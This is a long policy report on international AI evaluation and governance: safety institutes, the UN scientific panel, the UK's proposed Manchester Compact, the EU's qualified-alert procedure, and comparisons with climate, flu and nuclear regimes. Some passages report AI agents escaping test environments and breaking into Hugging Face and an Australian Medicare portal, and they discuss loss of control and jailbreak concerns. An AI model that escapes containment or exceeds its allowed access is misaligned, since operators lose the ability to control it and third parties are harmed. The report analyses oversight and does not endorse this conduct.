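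That month the members published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Few scientists would object to these points, but the members had not settled some harder questions, such as how much to publish about a test that could itself help an attacker. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back details of tests on weapons, hacking and jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

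The first full guide followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES 2026), published under the Network's new initials, is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests that a computer can mark. It addresses the problem from the reading test. It advises evaluators to score answers the same way every time, but allows them to give models different instructions if they want to know the best each model can do. It also recommends checking automatic marking against human judgement on a sample.

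The guide covers much less than the institutes' own work, leaving out tests of safeguards, AI agents and human uplift, and advice on interpreting results. Those are the areas where governments most need help judging frontier models. The members plan to work on agents next. Still, a new evaluator in a country without an institute can use the guide today, and it came from ten members whose governments disagree on many other issues.

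### Smaller groups

Two friendly governments can do more together than ten can. Under their 2024 agreement, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The Network's pilot and language tests, by contrast, used open-weight models that were already public.

After their test of o1, UK AISI and CAISI published no joint test of their own for 19 months. The next was of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps and the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 11. On the ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

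The joint test gave both governments one set of figures, whereas they had made separate estimates for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But a Chinese official has little reason to accept a comparison made by two of China's rivals.

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries, which are listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Germany, which still belongs to the Network only through the EU, signed a joint statement with Britain in June 2026. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information about frontier risks, technical standards and possible coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Such deals are quick to make, but they leave Britain knowing more than any of its partners because only Britain has an agreement with all the others.

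### From the UN Panel to Geneva

The UN Panel's findings reach governments through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's co-chairs present its report at the Dialogue's yearly session, and governments then discuss it with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue's own co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. The Dialogue is not a negotiation and cannot adopt rules.

The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Panel had released its preliminary report only days before, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so delegates had little time to study it. Guterres said the report offered independent science "drawn from every region, and available to every government". The Panel's main contribution to the session was this common set of findings, which a small country's delegate could use without relying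 on the United States or China.

Geneva also showed that agreement on facts can be far from agreement on action. Experts saw views of AI's risks converging, but Tanner and colleagues reported a widening divide between the US and China.

The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027, along with the Panel's second report. The review of the Global Digital Compact later that year will give governments a better chance to turn the discussion into commitments.

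### The Manchester Compact

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, is trying to get an agreement on action through the group (19 countries, the EU and the African Union). Burnham told the General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common principles and standards on transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, cites a Politico report that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

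On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails". He was speaking soon after a cyber-attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, describes as AI-fuelled. The Prime Minister's Office was more careful. It said that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools. The guardrails are:

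1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails could become rules fairly easily, because a government can set a deadline for reporting an incident or give named experts a right to test a model. The first is a goal that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, as UK AISI's directors had told Burnham the day before. The fourth may divide the G20, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep the model from bad actors afterwards. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government could see a strict version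 as an attack on its industry.

UK AISI has to turn these sentences into something engineers can follow. It started on 12 October with a paper on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, which Narayan described in his speech that day as an initial view. Its international standards are due before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation. A country without an institute could gain a great deal from this. But if British staff choose the tests, run them and interpret the results, that country will be in the same position as Kenya in the joint exercises.

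Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepts that governments may have to start using some safeguards sooner. They may well have to, given how quickly UK AISI has seen AI models' hacking ability grow.

He also told MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee on human rights had called for comprehensive legislation in September. The argument for waiting is that developers work across borders and would rather follow one set of rules. The argument against is that a country that dislikes the Compact could delay British law as well by dragging out the talks. Britain could avoid much of this problem by legislating now on incident reports, which it needs whatever the G20 decides, and leaving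 the rest for later.

Krasodomski (2026), in the December comment *How the UK should push for safer AI*, agrees that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but says it needs the US and China on board. He is surely right, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries, and an agreement among the other members would bind very few of the companies it was meant to cover. Britain's claim to be an honest broker is also weaker with China than with most other governments, since the British institute tests Chinese models together with the American institute.

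### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on little else. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and got into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from the US and might well assume that the American government was behind it. A quick message about what had happened and how to shut the agent out could stop them from retaliating. Something like this breach has already happened to a US ally, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, and the incident took months to become public.

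The channel would need someone on each side who could find out within hours what an agent had done, and a company willing to tell them. It would need very little shared science. National institutes have some of the right skills, but CAISSI cannot require developers to report anything.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included it. Until one does, neither side can easily hold the other to it. Even so, the two leaders' language is close to Burnham's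 first guardrail, so he can build on it.

### Why a rival may accept a report but not a tester

China takes part in both scientific panels and voted for the UN Panel's members. But China seems very unlikely to let CAISI test an unreleased Chinese model, and the US seems very unlikely to invite Chinese officials to test Claude, in both cases with good reason.

A government gives up very little by accepting a scientific report. The report draws on published studies, so no one has to share secrets, and the government's own experts can check the references and object. The government can also accept the findings without acting on them. Testing requires much more disclosure. To find out what a model can do, a tester may want a version without safeguards, and would learn how to use it for attacks while testing it. UK AISI works closely with a part of GCHQ, and CAISI works with American intelligence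 agencies. A Chinese company that gave either of them early access would be giving, or nearly giving, a foreign intelligence service access to its product.

Test results are also harder for the other side to check. If CAISI said that an unreleased Chinese model had a hidden backdoor, Beijing would want to see the tests, and CAISI might not want to share them. The Network's pilot showed how much a score can depend on small choices, even when everyone is trying to agree.

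The rule has two large exceptions. American, British and Chinese institutes can all test open-weight models without permission, and the US runs joint tests with Britain but voted against the UN Panel. Governments that want a shared account of the science can easily accept a report, but it is of little use with a government that distrusts the body producing it.

### Small clubs and universal bodies

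People who prefer the UN object that clubs of institutes leave out most of the world. The Network's ten members represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting every EU country. The other 158, including China, India and Brazil, have no seat. They will use the same models and face the same attacks, but they have no say in which languages or dangers the members test. Even membership may not bring much control, as Kenya found.

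The opposite complaint is that bodies open to everyone are slow and easy to block. Governments took 17 months to set up the UN Panel, while the two institutes published their result on Kimi K3 within a week.

The difference in speed is smaller than this suggests. The Network published its first guide 20 months after its first meeting, and the UN Panel published its first report about 21 months after the decision to create it. Clubs are fast when two or three members with money and staff do the work, and much slower when all ten have to agree on a text. The UN is also harder to block than people often say. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and the Panel went ahead although the US voted against it. But a powerful country can stay away, and a UN report on American models is less useful if American officials ignore it.

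A club of national institutes seems the better choice for developing test methods. A method has to work before it is worth spreading, and institutes that have run the tests are best placed to write it down. Leaving countries out does less damage here, provided that the guides are public and members let others try the tests themselves. An international panel seems better for establishing facts, because a finding that only American allies had a part in will persuade few people in Beijing or Brasília, however quickly it appears.

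The G20 is between the two. With the EU and the African Union as members, it represents about half the world's countries, including the US, China and India. But it normally works by consensus, so a single government could hold up the Manchester Compact, but not a report by the UN Panel.

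## How independent is each form?

People are more likely to trust a finding about AI if nobody with a stake in the answer could have changed it. A body's own government may want good news about its policies or domestic industry, and companies want good news about their products. Other states may try to keep awkward subjects out of a report.

Nearly every public body calls itself independent, so the table compares the four main bodies by who hires and dismisses their leaders, who pays for them, who decides what they publish, and who can cut off their access to models.

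| | CAISSI | UK AISI | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Commerce Department chooses the director | British government chooses the directors | Britain chose the chair, who appoints the writers | General Assembly appoints the members, who elect co-chairs |
| Money | $10 million a year from the US government | About eight times as much from the British government | Britain pays for much of the work | Voluntary contributions and UN staff |
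| Final say on publication | The administration | The institute, as part of a government department | The chair | The members |
| Access to unreleased models | If developers agree | If developers agree | None | None |

### CAISSI's year

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, then called CAISI. *Third AI leader out in a year* (Straight Arrow News) reports that he lasted four days. The department said it decided to "move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

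These accounts are compatible, because the department never said why it had changed its mind. It is fair to worry about a director who has just left Anthropic, since he would oversee tests of its models and might still own shares in it. But governments usually handle this by making the official sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the old employer. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody seems to have objected to that. The administration was in a public fight with Anthropic at the time, and that is probably why he lost the job.

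Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had not mentioned this. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press story on the center. Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, is running the center alongside his main job.

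The loss of two directors in four months weakens the center, even if each departure had an innocent explanation. A director who expects to stay for years can refuse to soften a finding. The acting head also has an agency to run, so he has less time to argue over findings, and his staff have seen how quickly his predecessors left.

The center's budget also leaves it dependent on others. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote in June that more of its research would help American developers compete. OpenAI's support is welcome but a little awkward, because a tester should not owe its budget to lobbying by a company it tests.

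The White House has asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which could further weaken the center's independence. On paper, they answer to NIST and the Commerce Department. Critics fear muted findings and politicised decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Others say that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

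Britain's experience gives the reply some support. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026 and received £120 million of new money in the next Budget. But it kept publishing results for American models, while CAISI had stopped publishing its separate assessments of them, reportedly on White House orders (The Standing, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations*, 2026). A testing body can evidently be close to the head of government and still publish. The Associated Press compares CAISI with America's road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. That agency also belongs to a department under the president, but it buys its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker cannot keep a model from it.

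A patron in the White House may not stay long either. In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the response to AI (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). By 20 November the Pentagon's chief information officer had replaced him (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026). If the center's influence depends on informal ties, it may have to rebuild them after each change of staff.

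### Testing a company that the government is fighting

The fight with Anthropic began early in 2026, when talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the US usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

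The label was not based on how well Claude worked. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the label. Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

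Many people saw the dispute as partly political from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" the previous autumn. On a Brookings podcast, the researcher Valerie Wirtschafter said politics was "front and center" for her, and that the White House saw Anthropic as closer to the Biden administration than its competitors were.

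The dispute matters for testing because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took its own action against Anthropic in June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent he was worried that people could jailbreak Anthropic's new models, Fable and Mythos. The government imposed export controls the next night, and Anthropic took the models offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit.

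The controls initially banned foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the US, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored access at the end of June, and Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use the word to mean something else, and Lutnick's standard is much vaguer.

Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had known about the jailbreak risk and had failed to honour Executive Order 14409. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had read Amazon's report thought that other models could do the same things and that the government had overreacted. A White House official insisted that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

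The technical worry was probably genuine, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's investors and had little reason to invent a problem. But the dispute makes it hard to tell whether the response was proportionate. A published CAISI test comparing Fable's safeguards with those of other American models would have helped a lot.

A dispute like this also makes people doubt later results. If CAISI reports a flaw in the next Claude model, Anthropic's supporters can call it retaliation, and if it finds none, the company's rivals can say the two sides made a deal. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a CAISI finding about Anthropic, and some cooperation survived, since the center used Anthropic's models in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. A second opinion from UK AISI would be the best reassurance, but the White House interrupted that too in September.

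### UK AISI between developers and ministers

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to UK AISI. The institute regained access 17 days after the White House's request became public. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

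Depending on a developer's goodwill can influence a tester even when nobody makes a threat. Staff at the AI Security Institute know that a developer who disliked a report could send its next model late, or not at all. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it advertises that its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from these companies is hard to avoid, because few people outside them know how to test frontier models, and the government pays less than industry does. But some of these staff may go back to industry, and a rule keeping them away from tests of former employers would be sensible.

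Some evidence suggests that the institute has remained independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and its alarming results on GPT-6.2 Astra were against OpenAI's commercial interest. But OpenAI had already given that model its highest cyber risk rating, so the results are weaker evidence of independence than publicly contradicting a developer would be.

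The institute's ties to ministers are just as close. Kyle dropped bias from its remit in 2025. Until September 2026, Jade Leung helped the institute test AI for dangers while advising the Prime Minister, and the Cabinet Office says her work as adviser also supported economic growth.

Ministers also hear from the companies directly. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham says his four guardrails came partly from the institute and partly from talks with leading developers, some of whom had told him that governments needed to intervene. This makes it less likely that developers had pressed the institute to tone down its warning, but also harder to know whose advice persuaded him.

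In October 2026, Taylor asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, called the institute's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but said that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the absence of a right to test models and a power to halt their deployment. The complaint is therefore mostly about Parliament and ministers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the UK government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

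Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on pre-release tests, help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and do more research on problems such as tracing what AI agents have done. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

Each proposal would reduce one kind of dependence and might add another. With a legal right of access, the institute would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but Washington could still put pressure on it. Building up an industry would make the institute less dependent on American laboratories but give it a stake in the success of British firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri partly avoid that conflict of interest by having a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, certify the firms.

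Neither proposal would protect the institute from its own ministers. Britain already gives this kind of protection to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes official economic forecasts. The Treasury pays for it, but the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. A similar rule for UK AISI, along with a duty to publish its main findings, would make its candour depend less on who is prime minister.

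### Who could influence the panels?

No single government can do to a member of the UN Panel what the Commerce Department did to Burns, because the whole General Assembly appoints members to fixed three-year terms. But members are unpaid and rely on salaries from their employers, which include four American technology companies and Sberbank.

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments disagreed about their own influence over the Panel but widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. He doubts they succeeded. Some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' research. Google, for example, faced this accusation in 2020 after it parted with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in a dispute over a paper.

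Four of the 40 members cannot control the report. A more serious problem is that industry funds much of the world's AI research. Oweke says this funding has pushed the field towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. A panel of only university professors would have the same problem, because it can't synthesise studies that nobody has funded.

Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with the narrower risk that a member favours an employer. The IPCC's policy, adopted in 2011, defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give somebody an unfair advantage. It does not count a strong scientific opinion as a conflict. Experts declare their interests, and a committee decides what to do about them. All the IPCC's member governments approved the policy, whereas the UN Panel's members have to work out their own.

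The Panel describes a health assistant from Sberbank, Neznamov's employer, without naming it. Declaring his job alone would not have helped a reader of that passage, because the passage doesn't name the assistant. Good rules would also require the Panel to record which members drafted or reviewed each section, and to keep members away from passages about their employers' products.

The International AI Safety Report is better protected from company influence, because none of its writers works for a frontier developer. However, UK AISI, which supplies most of the report's secretariat, needs the goodwill of the developers whose safety practices the report assesses. Nothing suggests that a developer has used this to influence the text, but moving the secretariat to a body that doesn't test models would remove doubt about the report's independence on this point.

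States can also put pressure on a panel through its funding and mandate. Only four donors funded the UN Panel's first report, and one of them could cause trouble by withdrawing. The General Assembly's review in 2027 may be a bigger risk, because governments that dislike the Panel's findings could try to narrow its scope. UN agencies also have their own interests, and Oweke describes them lobbying governments for larger mandates and giving self-serving advice about the rules.

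### Can a panel be both credible and legitimate?

Oweke argues that a scientific panel needs credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments, and that it can lose one while seeking the other. Credibility depends on sound methods and freedom to publish unwelcome evidence. Governments see a panel as legitimate when it addresses their priorities, includes people from countries like theirs and understands the politics of a decision. Too much government interference harms the science, but governments may ignore work they had no part in.

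Oweke's main examples are the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts keep control of the scientific assessment. He thinks this balance can make collective action possible, though he notes that approving the IPCC's summaries has become harder as climate change has become more political.

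The US government's behaviour suggests that involvement secures less loyalty than this argument implies. The US helped approve IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC and IPBES. It also voted against the UN Panel and declined to back the International AI Safety Report. It is hard to think of a procedure that would have satisfied the US in all these cases.

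Most other governments, the 117 that voted for the UN Panel's members, accepted a report that they would have no power to edit. The range of countries on the Panel probably mattered more to them than control of the text. But voting for a list of experts commits a government to very little. Their support will be better tested when the Panel publishes a finding that hurts one of them, such as that developers cannot make powerful open-weight models safe after release. China's government might then want the right to approve the summary.

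Oweke is mainly concerned with political and commercial influence on a panel's credibility, but a panel can also lose credibility without any government or company interfering. The clearest damage to the Panel's credibility so far came from errors in its summary, which look like the result of haste. Oweke does see the danger of speed, and points out that the Panel's thematic briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

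Some kinds of government involvement do little harm to a panel's credibility. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts along with the writers' replies, so anyone can see what changes a government requested and whether the writers made them. The UN Panel could invite comments in the same way, which would give governments a reason to read the drafts, and still leave the final decisions to its members.

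## Can the two forms be joined?

The European Union has already joined the two forms within its own borders. Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate models and demand changes, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model, and the Office then has to decide whether to act.

### How a qualified alert works

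According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU as a whole or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer. Panel members may use information they have gathered themselves, without waiting for the Office to supply it.

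The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of the 60, vote for the alert.
2. The panel sends it through a secure system that the Office provides.
3. The Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the alert. It may ask for more information first, and the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.
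4. If the Office wants to act, it informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask for changes, and three panel members advise on what to do.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for any change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

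The panel can ask for confidential information too. A third of the members, 20 people, have to support the request, and the Office decides whether to put it to the developer. Only the three members working on the task may read the answer. They get access for a limited time, after explaining in writing how they will protect the information.

The Office has to give reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. This seems the wrong way round, because a dismissed warning is usually more serious than a refused document. The panel can make the Office consider a warning, but can't make it act or explain its decision. The Office also helps run the panel's secretariat, and the Commission appoints the chair and can dismiss members who break the rules.

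### Who sits on the EU panel, and has it sent an alert?

The European Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They come from all 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and eight other countries, according to its list. The 11 members from those eight countries include two Americans and one Chinese researcher. Most members work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, is the chair.

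Bengio is a member, so he now has a part in three of the expert bodies that advise governments on frontier AI. The EU's rules on outside interests are stricter than the UN's. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interests. The four employees of American technology companies on the UN Panel could not all have joined the EU panel.

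The panel does not appear to have sent an alert, though the European Commission could have kept one confidential. The Commission has not announced any, and its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work up to 23 November 2026, mentions none.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained its full powers of investigation in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But applications to join the panel were open until mid-September 2025, and the Commission took more than eight months after that to appoint anyone, so there was nobody to send an alert for ten of the twelve months.

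The first real trial came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, more than two months later. Panel members then supplied questions for the information requests that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether the case had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

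The companies have replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines. The panel thus helped get information from two developers without a vote on an alert. One advantage of an alert in August is that the Office would have had two weeks to decide what to do.

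The Act may not cover the models involved in the summer's escapes. It generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt. If the exemption applies, an alert about an unreleased model might achieve very little. The Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 employees when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so the panel has more members than the unit has employees.

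This arrangement depends on one authority having power over the panel, the tester and the market. No authority has that power worldwide, and UK AISI has no duty to answer the UN Panel. But institutes and panels could agree to adopt some of the EU's rules, such as the two-week deadline and the restricted access to confidential documents.

### Climate: what government approval gains and costs

The IPCC's experts control its long reports, while governments approve the summaries for policymakers, as Oweke explains in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations. Delegates go through each summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that the evidence doesn't support.

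Governments find it hard to disown a finding they have approved. The IPCC's 2021 summary called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Every government represented accepted that sentence, including those of countries that depend on oil, so their diplomats could hardly dispute it at the next climate talks.

The drawback is that governments can remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected negotiations over who should pay. The charts stayed in the long report, which far fewer ministers read. Approval also does not guarantee support. In December 2018 the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" a report whose summary governments had approved by consensus two months earlier.

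An IPCC assessment takes years mainly because of the writing and review. The approval meeting lasts only a week or two, so an annual AI report could have one too. Speed is therefore a weaker objection to copying the meeting for AI than people often think. But a shocking test result that arrived the week after the meeting would have to wait a year for approval.

The larger difference from climate is who owns the evidence and who would have a veto. Much of the evidence on climate comes from publicly run satellites and weather stations, while a few companies, mostly in the US or China, hold much of the evidence on frontier AI. China's delegates could block a sentence on the dangers of open-weight models, and US delegates could block one on American companies' safety tests.

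Governments could instead approve only the terms they will all have to use, such as definitions and a scale for the severity of incidents. Shared terms are needed because existing definitions differ. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the UN Panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, which was published in September 2026. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon might meet the UN Panel's definition but not the report's, although Bengio leads both the Panel and the report's team.

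### Influenza: national laboratories and a shared assessment

The influenza network that the World Health Organization (WHO) has run since 1952 is the closest existing model for joining institutes to a panel. National laboratories in well over 100 countries collect samples from patients, identify the viruses and send a selection to a few reference laboratories. Twice a year, experts from the network compare the results and the WHO recommends which strains the next vaccines should protect against. No single country could judge this well from its own patients alone.

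The network works because laboratories use common methods and can send each other samples of the virus. If two laboratories disagree, a third can test the same sample. The network also survived years of worsening relations between the US and Chinese governments, with reference laboratories in Atlanta and Beijing both taking part, although the US left the WHO itself in January 2026.

Countries that only supply material for other people's work will eventually ask what they get for it. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute wasn't settled until 2011. Under the settlement, manufacturers that use the flu network help pay for it and promise some of their vaccines or other products for use in a pandemic. Kenya, whose staff judged answers for the International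 Network without running the models, could reasonably ask what it gets in return.

The comparison with flu viruses holds best for open-weight models. Any institute can download GLM-5.2 and send its test code to another institute, much as a laboratory sends a virus. But an unreleased model, unlike a flu virus found in a patient, belongs to a company. UK AISI can't send an unreleased OpenAI model to Nairobi, and OpenAI could stop cooperating if the institute sent even the test results.

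The timetable would also have to change. Flu is seasonal, so two meetings a year are enough for most purposes, but AI capabilities can change between meetings. GPT-5.6 Sol could not beat UK AISI's hardest test network, but OpenAI's next generation of models did within months. An AI network could keep the twice-yearly assessment, but it would need a way to send urgent findings between assessments.

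### Nuclear inspection: rights that come from a treaty

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter nuclear sites because states have agreed by treaty to let them in. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, must declare their nuclear material and accept inspections. The inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. For plutonium, they try to detect the loss of eight kilograms, roughly the amount that might be needed for a first bomb.

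These rights go much further than UK AISI's access to models, which a request from Washington was enough to interrupt. But they have gaps. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991. The agency then drew up a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but some countries still haven't accepted it. North Korea threw the inspectors out in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty a few weeks later.

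A nuclear inspector looks for a rare, heavy, radioactive metal, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes and hide on ordinary disks. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in large data centres, but they would learn little from that about what the models can do. A limit on computing power would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less.

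Like frontier AI developers, many nuclear operators are private companies, but their governments license them and are responsible for them under the nuclear treaty. The US does not license frontier models and says it won't. The treaty also places no inspection duties on the five countries whose weapons it recognises, including the US and China. An AI treaty on the same terms would leave out nearly all the models most worth inspecting. To be useful, it would have to bind the US and China first, which is almost the reverse of how nuclear inspection began.

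### What people have proposed, and what exists

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the options before national institutes or international panels existed. It described four possible institutions and drew on precedents such as the IPCC, the IAEA and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its co-authors included Bengio and Miles Brundage, who both now sit on the EU panel.

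| Proposal of 2023 | What it would do | Closest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The EU AI Office, but only for the European market; the International Network's voluntary guide |
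| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | None on the scale proposed |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work | UK AISI in part, as a national body |

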